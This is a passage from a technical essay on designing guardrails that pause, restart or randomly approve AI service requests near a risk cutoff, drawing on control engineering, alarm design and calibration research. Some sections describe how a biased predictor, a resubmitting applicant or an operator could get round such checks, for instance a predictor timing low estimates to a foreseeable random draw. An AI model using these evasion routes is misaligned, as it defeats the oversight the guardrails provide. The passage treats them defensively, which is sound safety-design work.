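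The same argument applies when p moves. Between one switch and the next, p itself has to move by more than the gap minus 2e. With a gap of 0.10 percentage points and errors of up to 0.03, that is 0.04 points. If all the rises and falls in p over a week add up to 0.4 points, the activity can switch at most eleven times, however often the guardrail checks.

### A hundred hours near the cutoff

Suppose a service handles one request an hour and is running at the start. Its true risk is 0.95% for 20 hours, 1.01% for the next 40, 0.95% for another 20 and 0.85% for the last 20. During the 40 hours when the true risk is above the 1% cutoff, the estimates alternate between 0.98% and 1.02%. In the other hours, they stay within 0.02 percentage points of the true risk.

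With a single cutoff at 1%, the service stops at each reading of 1.02% and restarts at each reading of 0.98%. A gap centred on the cutoff, with a start below 0.95% and a stop at 1.05%, prevents this repeated switching by keeping the service on throughout. A safety version puts the whole gap below the cutoff, stopping at 1% and restarting only below 0.9%. The last column shows the loss compared with running the service exactly when p is below 1%, using the running example's benefit of 1 and harm of 100.

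| Rule | Switches | Hours running above 1% | Acceptable hours lost | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 1% | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Start below 0.95%, stop at 1.05% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Start below 0.9%, stop at 1% | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1.01 |

If switching itself loses no value, the single cutoff loses the least. The centred gap does better than the single cutoff once each switch loses more than 0.005 units, and the safety version does better than the single cutoff once each switch loses more than about 0.02 units. But if 1% is a limit that protects other people, the centred gap is unacceptable, because it can keep a service running above the limit indefinitely.

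The safety version loses the 20 hours after the danger has passed, when the risk is back at 0.95% but the estimates never fall below 0.9%. A single cutoff lowered to 0.9% would have lost the first 20 hours as well, and would switch back and forth whenever the risk settled near 0.9%.

### One bad reading can last for days

A bad estimate can affect the decision for much longer with two thresholds than with a single cutoff, where its effect ends when the next estimate arrives. Suppose p stays at 0.95% and the hourly errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. Under the safety version, both thresholds are 2.5 standard deviations away, so each reading has a 0.6% chance of crossing the threshold that would pause or restart the service. The running and paused periods each last about 161 hours on average, so the service is off half the time even though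 its risk never reaches the cutoff. A single cutoff at 1% would pause it only 0.6% of the time.

The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when errors have a fixed maximum. A designer can reduce the problem by requiring two consecutive readings at or above 1% before a pause. The average run then lasts about 26,000 hours, or nearly three years, but the service keeps running for at least an extra hour after the risk actually rises.

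Someone who wants to shut the service down benefits from the same property. If the true risk is 0.95%, pushing one estimate up by 0.05 points can close the service for days. Getting the service to run when it should be paused is harder at first. If the true risk is 1.001% and the service is paused, restarting it takes an estimate more than 0.101 points too low, compared with just over 0.001 points under a single cutoff. Once it is running, estimates just over 0.001 points too low are again enough to keep it on.

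A gap also doesn't protect against a predictor that underestimates every risk by the same amount. That requires a margin. A designer can combine the two by stopping the service at t − e and restarting it below t − 3e. Every running service then has a risk below t, and a service whose risk is constant switches at most once. However, a stopped service may stay off even when its risk is well below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1% and errors of up to 0.2 percentage points, the service stops at a predicted risk of 0.8% and restarts below 0.4%, so a restart is guaranteed only if the true risk is below 0.2%.

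### Switching between controllers

Control engineers face a similar problem when a computer has to choose between several controllers for a machine. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, study such a computer, called a supervisor, which compares several models of a machine with unknown properties. Each model has a monitoring signal, which is small when the model fits the machine's behaviour. The supervisor switches controllers only when the signal for the current controller's model is at least 1 + h times the smallest signal, where h is a positive constant.

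They prove that, with m candidates, the number of switches over any period is at most

1 + m + (m / ln(1 + h)) × ln(S₁/S₀),

where S₀ is the smallest signal at the start of the period and S₁ is the signal of any one candidate at the end. The proof requires signals that, after suitable rescaling, are continuous, increasing and never close to zero. With two controllers and a tenfold growth in the signal, the bound is 51 switches for h = 10% and 14 for h = 50%.

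The bound holds for any candidate, so if the rescaled signal of just one candidate stops growing, the supervisor eventually stops switching. Earlier work had relied on the switching stopping, but that generally requires a machine without noise or disturbances. The 2003 bound is useful because it limits the switching even when noise keeps it going forever.

Another way to prevent rapid switching is a dwell time, a minimum period between switches. Hespanha and colleagues point out that a controller may perform unacceptably before the supervisor is allowed to replace it. In some nonlinear systems, the state can even grow without limit in that time. A guardrail with a dwell time on stopping would face the same danger.

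The Simplex architecture avoids this by treating stopping and restarting differently. It pairs a high-performance controller that may be unsafe with a simpler backup that engineers trust, and a decision module switches to the backup when the system approaches the edge of its safe region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the backup then stays in control forever. The traditional design is therefore a form of hysteresis with no restart threshold. In the paper's version, the high-performance controller is a neural network, which is retrained to make it safer and can regain control.

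Other designs restrict when the backup can hand back control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) imposes a dwell time only after a switch to the backup, so that the system can settle first. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the backup hands back control only when a measure of the system's distance from its resting point falls to a set fraction of its limit, such as 80%. This applies the two-threshold rule to safety, with the gap between the thresholds entirely on the safe side of the limit.

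### Alarms in factories and hospitals

Too many alarms can be as dangerous as too few. In the ten minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) describes the accident and analyses two common remedies for excessive alarms. A deadband sounds the alarm at one limit and clears it at a lower one. A delay-timer sounds the alarm only after several readings in a row have crossed the limit.

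Adnan used flow data from an oil-sands plant, with one reading a second, to calculate the effect of different delay-timers. Requiring five consecutive readings instead of two cut both the false alarm rate and the missed alarm rate from 3.19% to 0.02%, but raised the average delay in detecting a fault from 1.28 to 6.37 seconds. The calculation assumes that successive readings are independent. The improvement would be smaller in a plant where errors persist from one second to the next.

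Widening a deadband, by contrast, can shorten the average detection delay. In a simulated example with an alarm limit of about 2, widening the deadband from 1 unit to 4 reduced the delay from about 1.0 readings to 0.54, because the alarm was often already on when the fault began. With the wider deadband, the alarm clears only when a reading falls to about −2, which is as rare in normal operation as a reading above 2. The alarm is therefore on about half the time when nothing is wrong. Similarly, a guardrail with a very wide gap between its stopping and restarting thresholds would appear to detect danger quickly if it had never allowed the service to restart.

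Hospitals have mostly studied alarm delays. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* covers 94,575 hours of monitoring from 3,430 patients. For an alarm that sounds when blood oxygen falls below 85%, waiting 40 seconds instead of 20 would cut the expected number of alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day, or 44%. But staff would hear about a patient who is really in trouble 20 seconds later. Most alarms are brief. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan neonatal unit, found that 87% lasted 30 seconds or less.

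These projections come from replaying old records, so they can't show whether patients would have been as safe with fewer alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* calls its estimates hypothetical maximums and says it is debatable whether changing the alarm limits is clinically safe.

A delay before pausing a service adds risk, while a delay before restarting it loses only useful time, provided that the pause itself is safe. Pausing corresponds to sounding an alarm and restarting to clearing one, and industrial alarm systems can already treat the two differently. An OPC Foundation specification includes an "off-delay", which keeps an alarm active for a short time after the reading drops back below the limit. A cautious guardrail could pause on the first high estimate and restart only after several low ones.

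### When switching costs money

Expensive switching can justify two thresholds even when the estimate is perfectly accurate. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk. The best policy has two trigger prices. The firm should enter only when the price is some margin above its variable cost plus interest on the entry cost. It should leave only when the price is some margin below its variable cost minus interest on the exit cost.

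For example, suppose each unit costs $10 to make, and the interest on the entry and exit costs comes to $2 and $1 per unit, respectively. A firm with no uncertainty about future prices would enter at $12 and leave at $9. With a fluctuating price, the entry trigger is above $12 and the exit trigger is below $9. The firm gains by waiting because the price may move back, and the money spent on switching would then be wasted. At $11, it is therefore optimal for an active firm to keep producing and for an idle firm to stay out.

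Dixit found that the gap between the two thresholds is significant even when switching costs are small. A later paper, *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, extends the analysis to a broader class of price movements and shows that the gap tends to widen as unrecoverable costs grow. Greater volatility doesn't always widen the gap, because the effect depends on the process that drives the price.

For an AI service, switching costs include interrupted tasks, lost customers and the staff time needed to check a restart. These costs give an operator a good reason to keep running when the price is slightly below cost. They are a weaker reason to keep running when the risk is slightly above a limit, because the operator saves the switching cost while other people bear the extra risk. If the limit is firm, high switching costs should lower the restart threshold and leave the stopping threshold unchanged.

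### The same evidence with different results

Under the safety version, two identical services with an estimated risk of 0.95% can get different decisions because one was running and the other was paused. In Dixit's model, the difference is justified because an idle firm has yet to pay the cost of entry. If restarting costs nothing, the only justification is to avoid repeated switching between running and paused, and the owner of the paused service may reasonably object.

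Operators can also exploit the difference between the two thresholds. An operator could launch a restricted version with a risk of 0.85%, then add features until the risk reaches 0.99%, even though the full version could not have been started at that risk. The designer can prevent this by treating each major change as a new start.

The rule also needs a starting state and a reliable record of the current state. If the guardrail crashes while a service is paused and restarts with "running" as its default, the service will resume at an estimate of 0.95%. Defaulting to "paused" is safer, but every service whose estimate is between the two thresholds would then stay off after a crash.

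Hysteresis can't soften a one-off decision because there is no earlier state to use. If the guardrail treats every new request as stopped, the starting threshold becomes an ordinary cutoff with a margin. Randomizing can still soften a one-off decision.

### Pausing and resuming an AI service

Some proposed monitors for AI agents use separate thresholds. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) gives each agent a score that falls as the agent becomes less reliable. An agent moves from "Safe" to "Watch" at 85 or below and returns at 88 or above, and it moves from "Watch" to "Alert" below 70 and returns at 73 or above. The gaps are meant to stop the score from jittering between states. By the bound above, a 3-point gap tolerates errors of up to about 1.5 points in either direction, so users would need to know whether the monitor's scores are that accurate.

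*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) adds a rule about who may restart an agent. The system halts when its measured drift from a fixed baseline reaches a threshold. If the drift falls back within a set period, the agent can go through a normal recovery. If the drift stays high for the whole period, an authority outside the system must decide what to do about the halt, and the system cannot clear it by changing its own baseline. Leaving this decision to an outside authority is useful wherever a predictor might have a hidden tendency to report low risks, because one low estimate would otherwise be enough to restart the service.

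Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles 1,000 customer requests an hour, with a limit of 1% on the probability that a request ends in harm. Past checks suggest that the company's estimates of this probability are accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, so it pauses the agent when the estimate reaches 0.95%. It restarts the agent only after three estimates in a row are below 0.85% and someone outside the team that runs the agent has approved the restart.

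After a software update, the estimate rises from 0.80% to 0.96%, and the agent pauses at once. Engineers undo part of the update, which brings the estimate down to 0.90%. The true risk is now between 0.85% and 0.95%, which is within the limit, but the agent stays paused for another twelve hours until a second fix brings the estimate to 0.82%. If the true risk during those hours is 0.90%, each request would have been worth 0.1 units on average, so the twelve-hour wait loses 1,200 units. The three-reading rule and the approval add a few more hours.

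While the agent is paused, it handles no real requests, so the company has to get new estimates another way, such as by replaying old requests or running the agent on test cases in a closed environment. If these are easier than real requests, the estimates may fall below 0.85% even if the agent hasn't improved. If the company runs no tests, the estimate may stay at its last value, which would make the pause permanent.

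## Randomized and smoothed rules

A guardrail can avoid a sharp cutoff, even in a one-off decision, by deciding borderline cases at random. It approves each request with a probability a(q) that falls gradually as the estimated risk q rises. For example, it might approve a request 75% of the time if the estimated risk is 0.5%, but only 25% of the time if it is 1.5%.

If a distortion shifts the estimate by e, the chance of approval changes by at most S × e, where S is the steepest slope of a(q). With S = 50, a distortion of 0.02 percentage points (0.0002) changes the chance by at most 0.01, or one percentage point. Under a hard cutoff, the same distortion can change it from 0 to 100%.

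### Turning noise into a smooth rule

The simplest way to build such a rule is to keep the hard cutoff and add random noise to the estimate. Suppose the guardrail draws z uniformly from −1 to +1 percentage points and allows the request if q + z is below 1%. A request with q = 0.5% passes if z is below 0.5 points, which happens 75% of the time. The chance of passing falls linearly from 1 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 2%, so S is 50. Uniform noise of total width w gives S = 1/w. For any other noise, S is the maximum of its probability density.

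The same method works on rules more complicated than a cutoff. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, prove that adding evenly spread noise to an estimate smooths any bounded function of it. If the noise has width w, two estimates a distance e apart produce ranges of noisy values that overlap except for a share e/w of each. A neural network or a committee that sees only the noisy value therefore can't have chances of approval for the two estimates that differ by more than e/w. A later step that could also read the original estimate could undo the smoothing.

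Economists have long used another smooth rule, the quantal response, to describe people who usually but not always choose the better option. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, use it as a decision rule for acting on predictions. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected value, where β sets how sharply the rule responds. For a guardrail, this gives

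a(q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(B − qC))),

with a steepest slope of βC/4. If B = 1 and C = 100, then β = 2 gives S = 50. A harmless request passes 88% of the time and one with a 3% risk passes 1.8% of the time. Unlike the straight ramp, this curve never quite reaches 0 or 1.

### The price of a gentle slope

Suppose for now that every estimate is correct. Refusing a request whose risk is x below the cutoff loses C × x on average, and so does approving one whose risk is x above it. The expected loss from a smoothed rule is therefore C × x multiplied by its chance of making the wrong choice.

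If a rule with a slope of at most S approves a request exactly at the cutoff t with a probability of at least one half, its chance of approving a request at a distance x above the cutoff is at least 1/2 − Sx. The expected loss there is at least Cx(1/2 − Sx), which peaks at C/(16S) when x = 1/(4S). If the probability at the cutoff is at most one half, the same argument applies to wrong refusals just below it. So every rule with a slope of at most S has an expected loss of at least C/(16S) at some level of risk, as long as t is at least 1/(4S). A straight ramp of slope S, with a 50% chance of approval at the cutoff, has an expected loss that never exceeds C/(16S).

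With C = 100 and S = 50, the worst expected loss is 0.125 units per decision, at risks of 0.5% and 1.5%. A request with a 0.5% risk is worth 0.5 units, and the ramp turns it down one time in four.

The centred ramp also approves some requests above the cutoff, which is unacceptable if the cutoff is a firm limit. A cautious ramp has to reach zero at t. At a distance x below the cutoff, the chance of approval is at most Sx, so the expected loss is at least Cx(1 − Sx). This loss peaks at x = 1/(2S), where it is C/(4S), four times the peak for the centred ramp. With S = 50, the peak is at zero risk, where even a harmless request is approved only half the time.

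The table applies these rules to the running example of 10,000 requests with risks spread evenly from 0 to 2%.

| Rule | Chance of approval | Largest change from a 0.02-point distortion | Worst expected loss per request | Value lost, out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | drops from 1 to 0 at 1% | 100 points | 0 | 0 |
| Centred ramp, S = 500 | falls from 1 to 0 between 0.9% and 1.1% | 10 points | 0.0125 | 8 |
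| Centred ramp, S = 50 | falls from 1 to 0 between 0 and 2% | 1 point | 0.125 | 833 |
| Cautious ramp, S = 500 | falls from 1 to 0 between 0.8% and 1% | 10 points | 0.05 | 33 |
| Cautious ramp, S = 50 | falls from one half to 0 between 0 and 1% | 1 point | 0.5 | 1,667 |

Limiting the distortion's effect to one percentage point therefore loses a third of the total value, even with the centred ramp. No other rule with S = 50 loses less in this example, and the quantal response with the same steepest slope loses about 1,094 units. The centred ramp approves 5,000 requests on average, as many as the perfect rule, but these requests are riskier and lead to about 33 harmful events instead of 25.

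The narrow ramp loses very little because it randomizes only on requests whose value, positive or negative, is close to zero. In general, the loss from a centred ramp is inversely proportional to the square of S, while the influence of a distortion over one request is proportional to S. Making the ramp ten times as steep therefore cuts the loss by a factor of 100 but gives a distortion ten times as much influence.

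As with a margin, an operator who cares only about total value has no reason to use the wide ramp if the estimates are reliably accurate to within 0.02 points. A hard cutoff then loses at most 0.02 units per request, while the wide ramp loses up to 0.125 even when the estimates are exactly right.

A cautious ramp doesn't replace a margin either. A request with a 1.01% risk has a 5% chance of approval under the narrow cautious ramp if its estimate is 0.02 percentage points too low. To enforce the limit despite distortions of up to m, the ramp's approval probability has to reach zero at t − m. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points and a ramp from 0.6% to 0.8%, the loss is about 233 units, compared with 100 for the margin alone.

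Low cutoffs make a gentle slope impractical. A cautious ramp with slope S and cutoff t approves a harmless request with probability at most S × t. If S is 50 and t is one in a million, that is at most one approval in 20,000 attempts on average. Approving the request every time requires a slope of at least 1/t, and a distortion e can then change the approval probability by e/t. As with a margin, the protection depends on the size of the error relative to the cutoff.

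### The same hundred approvals

Smoothing limits what a distortion can do to any one request. When risks are evenly spread, it doesn't limit the total.

Under a hard cutoff, underestimating every risk by 0.02 percentage points adds 100 approvals in the running example. With a ramp from 0 to 2%, the same error raises the chance of approval by one percentage point for nearly all 10,000 requests, which adds about 100 approvals on average. With the narrow ramp, it raises the chance by about ten percentage points for 1,000 requests, which again adds about 100. A flatter slope reduces the effect on each request but affects more requests, so the average total stays about the same.

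An outsider who earns something from every approval therefore gains just as much as before, but loses the ability to choose which requests are approved. Suppose ten borderline requests serve one particular purpose and a predictor underestimates the risk of only those ten. A hard cutoff approves all ten, while the wide ramp adds a tenth of an approval on average. Smoothing therefore helps against a distortion that targets a few important decisions, but does little against one that shifts every estimate slightly.

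The wide ramp also helps when many requests have risks near the cutoff. If 2,000 requests have risks between 1.00% and 1.02%, the distortion makes the hard cutoff approve all of them, but it adds only 20 approvals under the wide ramp. The ramp already approves about half of these requests without any distortion. With N requests, the distortion adds at most N × S × e approvals on average under the ramp, which is 100 in this example. The operator can calculate this limit without knowing how many requests lie near the cutoff.

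### Forecasts that are nearly right and always wrong

So far, distortion has meant the gap between the estimate and the reference probability for each request. In practice nobody can observe that gap, so people check calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and likewise for every other forecast. A predictor can be almost perfectly calibrated and still lead to the wrong decision every time.

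*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which the forecast chance of rain is 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. Yet moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days.

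Hartline and colleagues compare several measures of error, which disagree completely about this forecaster.

- The distance to calibration is the average amount by which the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. Here it is 0.01 percentage points.
- The expected calibration error is the average gap between each forecast and how often it rains on the days with that forecast. Here it is 50.01 points.
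- The calibration decision loss is the most that anyone could gain by replacing each forecast with the true frequency behind it, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The umbrella carrier would go from always wrong to always right, so the loss is 1, the highest possible value.

The last of these, introduced by Hu and Wu in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), allows any correction, including the complete reversal this forecaster needs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies versions that allow only certain kinds of correction.

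A guardrail can fail in the same way. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are certain to cause harm and the others are harmless. A predictor that can tell them apart assigns 0.99% to the harmful requests and 1.01% to the rest. An auditor who groups all estimates near 1% finds that 1% of these requests end in harm, as predicted. But a hard cutoff at 1% approves only the 100 harmful requests and loses 9,900 units. The predictor's estimates are far from the reference probabilities, because its evidence would justify 100% for the harmful requests and 0% for the rest. The calibration check misses this error because it pools the two groups.

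Randomizing approval with the ramp from 0 to 2% gives each harmful request a 50.5% chance of approval and each harmless one a 49.5% chance. The expected loss is 99 units, a hundredth of the loss under the hard cutoff.

### Why the loss falls only with the square root

Hartline and colleagues prove that this remedy works in general. Let e now stand for the distance to calibration, which is an average distortion of a sort. If a decision maker adds noise of a typical size σ to the forecasts and acts on the result, the decision loss is at most of the order of

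σ + e/σ.

The first term is the harm from the noise, which pushes forecasts away from their correct values. The second comes from the original miscalibration. The forecasts are within e of calibrated ones on average, so after adding the noise, the two sets of forecasts differ in distribution by only about e/σ. As with a wider ramp, more noise increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when σ is about √e, and the loss is then also about √e, ignoring constant factors. For the rain forecaster, e is 0.0001, so the best σ is about one percentage point, and the bound on the loss is about 2% of the stakes, again ignoring constant factors.

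No other way of treating the forecasts can improve on the square root in general. To prove this, Hartline and colleagues construct a forecaster that gives either 49% or 51% when e is again 0.0001. In 99 cases out of 100, the forecast equals the true chance of rain. In the remaining case, it is 49% when rain is certain or 51% when rain is impossible. Changing these misleading forecasts to 50% would make the forecaster calibrated. This moves one forecast in 100 by one percentage point, an average of 0.01 points per forecast. Someone with the corrected forecasts makes the right umbrella decision 50.99% of the time. Someone with only the original forecasts can't tell which ones are misleading and is right at most 50.49% of the time, with or without noise. The gap is half a percentage point, or √e/2.

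The guarantee is for payoffs between 0 and 1, so the loss it allows grows when severe harms widen the range of payoffs. In the running example, the payoff from a request ranges from −99 to 1. A loss of 2% of that range is 2 units per request, twice the benefit of approving a harmless one. The loss with noise was far smaller in the example with 100 harmful requests, but a designer can't count on that without knowing more about the predictor's errors.

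Training a predictor directly for decisions is also better than repairing it with noise. In sequential forecasting, a forecaster predicts each day's weather, which an opponent chooses. Known methods can reduce the distance to calibration to the order of 1/√T after T days. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that no method can do better against every opponent. Their opponent makes rain more likely when there has been more rain than the forecasts implied. If coin flips decided the weather, a forecaster could cancel past errors by shifting later forecasts slightly the other way, but against Ji and Gu's opponent this shift creates a measurable bias of its own.

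Adding noise to such a forecaster guarantees a decision loss on the order of the square root of 1/√T, which is 10% after 10,000 days, ignoring constants. Methods designed to minimize the calibration decision loss directly achieve a loss on the order of 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and constants, this is 1% over the same period.

### Choosing the amount of noise

To set σ, the operator needs an estimate of e from past cases. Gopalan and colleagues recommend the smooth calibration error, which adds up forecast errors using weights that change only gradually with the forecast, so opposite errors at nearly equal forecasts cancel. This measure is within a factor of two of a standard version of the distance to calibration, and the operator can estimate it from a sample of predictions and outcomes.

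They also show that noise can erase useful differences between predictions. Suppose two predictors each face two equally common cases, one harmful and one harmless. The first predicts just above 50% for the harmful case and just below 50% for the harmless one, and the second does the reverse. With a cutoff of 50%, the first is always right and the second always wrong, although they have the same smooth calibration error. With noise added, both are right about half the time. In the guardrail example, a predictor that assigned 1.01% to the 100 harmful requests and 0.99% to the others would earn 9,900 units with a hard cutoff and only 99 with the ramp. The guarantee that Gopalan and colleagues prove compares the noisy predictor with other noisy predictors, because no method could match the best use of the noiseless ones.

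Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use random rounding instead of noise. The decision maker randomly rounds each prediction to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original prediction, and then acts on the rounded value. If the grid points are 0%, 2%, 4% and so on, an estimate of 0.5% is rounded to 0% with probability 3/4 and to 2% with probability 1/4. A guardrail with a 1% cutoff allows the request at 0% and refuses it at 2%, so this rule is exactly the ramp with S = 50.

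They pair the rounding with a new error measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, and use it to choose the grid from the data. If the measure is at most α, rounding on a suitable grid keeps the possible gain from swapping decisions below 4α for every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. With T observed outcomes, the measure can be estimated with an error on the order of 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The smooth calibration error can be estimated with similar precision, but the bound it gives on decision loss depends on its square root, and Bairaktari and colleagues confirm that the square root is unavoidable. With 10,000 outcomes, taking the square root would raise the uncertainty from the order of 1% to the order of 10%.

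Always rounding down preserves most of these guarantees but makes the measure discontinuous in the predictions. For the guardrail, rounding down would send every estimate below 2% to zero, which would only move the hard cutoff to 2%. Bairaktari and colleagues leave open whether the quantal response could do as well as rounding.

In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) doubt that the extreme examples matter much in practice. They added noise to the raw scores of image classifiers, which makes the expected calibration error a continuous measure, and compared the result with the usual estimate. The two were nearly identical on three standard image collections. But both methods pool nearby forecasts, so neither would detect a pattern hidden in the last decimals. Hartline and colleagues note that if a predictor's bias changes only gradually with its forecast, the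 square-root bound on the expected calibration error holds without any noise. The case for noise is therefore stronger when a designer suspects a hidden tendency than when the designer is worried about honest error.

In the learning method of *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026), randomizing over several predictors is essential if the result has to serve users with many different payoffs, since each predictor may do well for different users. For a single known payoff, picking the best predictor is enough. Likewise, an operator with one fixed cutoff and good outcome data could test what happens just above and below it, and may not need a lottery.

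### Trying again until it works

If every submission gets a fresh draw, an applicant can keep trying. A request with a chance a of approval passes at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n.

The table applies this to the ramp from 0 to 2%.

| Estimated risk | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
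| 1.9% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With enough attempts, the ramp becomes a hard cutoff again, now at 2%. If all 10,000 applicants keep trying, all their requests pass and the total value falls to zero. The cautious ramp is safer because repeated attempts only turn it into an ordinary cutoff at 1%. The quantal response is the most vulnerable to repeated attempts, since every request has some chance of passing.

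Repetition also magnifies distortions. If the risk estimate for a request at 1.9% is 0.02 points too low, the request's chance of approval on one attempt rises from 5% to 6%. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one approval rises from 40% to 46%, so a rule that limits the change to one percentage point per attempt can allow a change of six points over ten attempts.

Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data, requires each output to be nearly as likely whether or not the data include a particular person. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) lists two of its properties. First, later processing can't weaken the guarantee, so a decision rule applied to a noisy estimate keeps the estimate's privacy protection. Second, a combination of private procedures is still private, but the privacy loss accumulates with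 each one. For example, an attacker who sees many noisy answers to the same question can average the noise away.

The noise that Hartline and colleagues use satisfies a version of this definition, with nearby forecasts instead of nearly identical databases. It limits both the ratio and the difference between the chances of approval at two nearby forecasts. With Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, and S = 50, a request at 5% has a 0.92% chance of approval. A distortion of 0.02 points raises this to about 0.93%. A limit on the slope alone would allow it to rise to 1.92%, doubling a patient attacker's success rate.

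To stop users from getting a request allowed by resubmitting it, the guardrail can make one random draw per request and reuse it. For example, it can compute a number between 0 and 1 from the request and a secret key, and allow the request if the number is below a(q). The number looks random but is always the same for the same request.

A reworded request would get a new number, so the operator has to tie the draw to something harder to change, such as the customer's account and the purpose of the request. Deciding which requests count as the same also involves borderline cases. A fixed draw gives each request a secret cutoff between 0 and 2%. An applicant who can submit slightly different versions under the same draw can gradually locate that cutoff, after which a tiny distortion is again enough to change the decision.

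Using one random cutoff for all of a day's requests would link their outcomes too closely. Each request would have the same chance of approval as before, but all of them would pass or fail together. A day with a cutoff near 2% would bring almost 10,000 approvals and about 100 harmful events. On most days, underestimating every risk by 0.02 percentage points would also be certain to change about 100 decisions.

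Applicants can get past a hard cutoff by varying a request until the predictor makes a mistake in their favour. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports tests in which one model generated 16 answers, another scored them, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. The thresholds had a certified error rate of 5% for single answers, but after this selection the observed error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairs of models. A fixed draw does nothing to prevent these errors. An operator who expects people to submit the best of many versions should set the threshold using requests that have gone through the same selection.

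### Is a lottery fair?

A randomized guardrail can approve one applicant's request and refuse another's even though both have the same estimated risk. The refused applicant can complain that nothing about the request explains the difference. A hard cutoff would always treat the two requests the same way.

But a hard cutoff treats nearly equal requests as differently as possible. A request at 0.999% always passes and one at 1.001% never does, though no predictor could reliably tell them apart. On the wide ramp, the first passes 50.05% of the time and the second 49.95%.

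Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, make this the definition of fair classification. They start from a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, such as how far apart they are in creditworthiness for a loan. A randomized rule is fair if the probabilities of its outcomes differ between any two people by no more than that measure. For a yes-or-no decision, this means their chances of a yes can differ by at most that measure. If the measured difference between two requests is S times the gap between their estimates, this condition is the same as the limit on the slope.

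A rule that meets the condition always exists, since giving everyone the same chance satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues then look for the fair rule that loses the least, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. In the running example with S = 50, that rule is the ramp from 0 to 2%, so the 833 units are the loss due to the fairness condition.

Choosing how to measure the difference between cases is the hard part. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might set it. A guardrail that uses its own predictor's estimates as the measure does not meet that standard. If the predictor overstates the risk of one group's requests, the rule will treat that group unfairly even if it is smooth.

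Randomness also distributes mistakes unevenly. The wide ramp refuses a request with a 0.2% risk one time in ten and one with a 0.8% risk four times in ten, although a perfect rule would approve both. If small firms tend to submit the riskier requests, they bear most of the wrong refusals. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) analyses noise that a government agency adds to a figure before comparing it with a threshold. In the worst case, the bound on the difference between two cases' error rates is one half, which is roughly the difference between a case at the threshold, where about half of decisions are wrong, and a case far from it, where almost none are.

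*Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, Hay and colleagues, 2019) examines two real decisions about who receives resources or benefits. It finds that the greater noise required by strict privacy constraints can affect some groups much more than others. An operator who adds noise should therefore check who is wrongly refused, as well as how many.

### Who answers for the draw?

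When a randomized guardrail approves a request that leads to harm, the operator may have to explain that the request had a 1.5% risk and was approved by a random draw. A narrow ramp makes this easier to defend, because every request approved by chance is close to the cutoff. A cautious ramp makes it easier still, because chance can then only cause acceptable requests to be refused.

Randomness also makes some checks harder. An auditor can test a hard cutoff by submitting the same request again and comparing the decisions. If the rule makes a new random draw each time, an auditor needs about 10,000 attempts to tell a 50% chance of approval from a 51% chance. A distortion in the estimate therefore achieves less against a smoothed rule, but it is also harder to spot in the decisions. If the operator records the estimate and the draw for every request, an auditor can replay each decision exactly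 and check the estimates for distortions.

Smooth rules are also easier to audit. Tang and colleagues consider predictions of complicated outcomes described by m features. If users always take the action that looks best, checking whether a predictor's estimates of loss can be trusted requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the square root of m. If users follow the quantal response instead, the number needn't depend on m, because a small error in the prediction no longer causes a jump in behaviour.

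Whoever controls the random draw controls every decision on the ramp. If a predictor with a hidden tendency could foresee the draw, it could lower an estimate just enough whenever the draw was favourable, and the limit on its influence would no longer hold. So the guardrail should finalize the estimate before it computes or reveals the draw, and separate code should make the draw with a key that the predictor can't read.

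## Review, delay and restricted service for borderline cases

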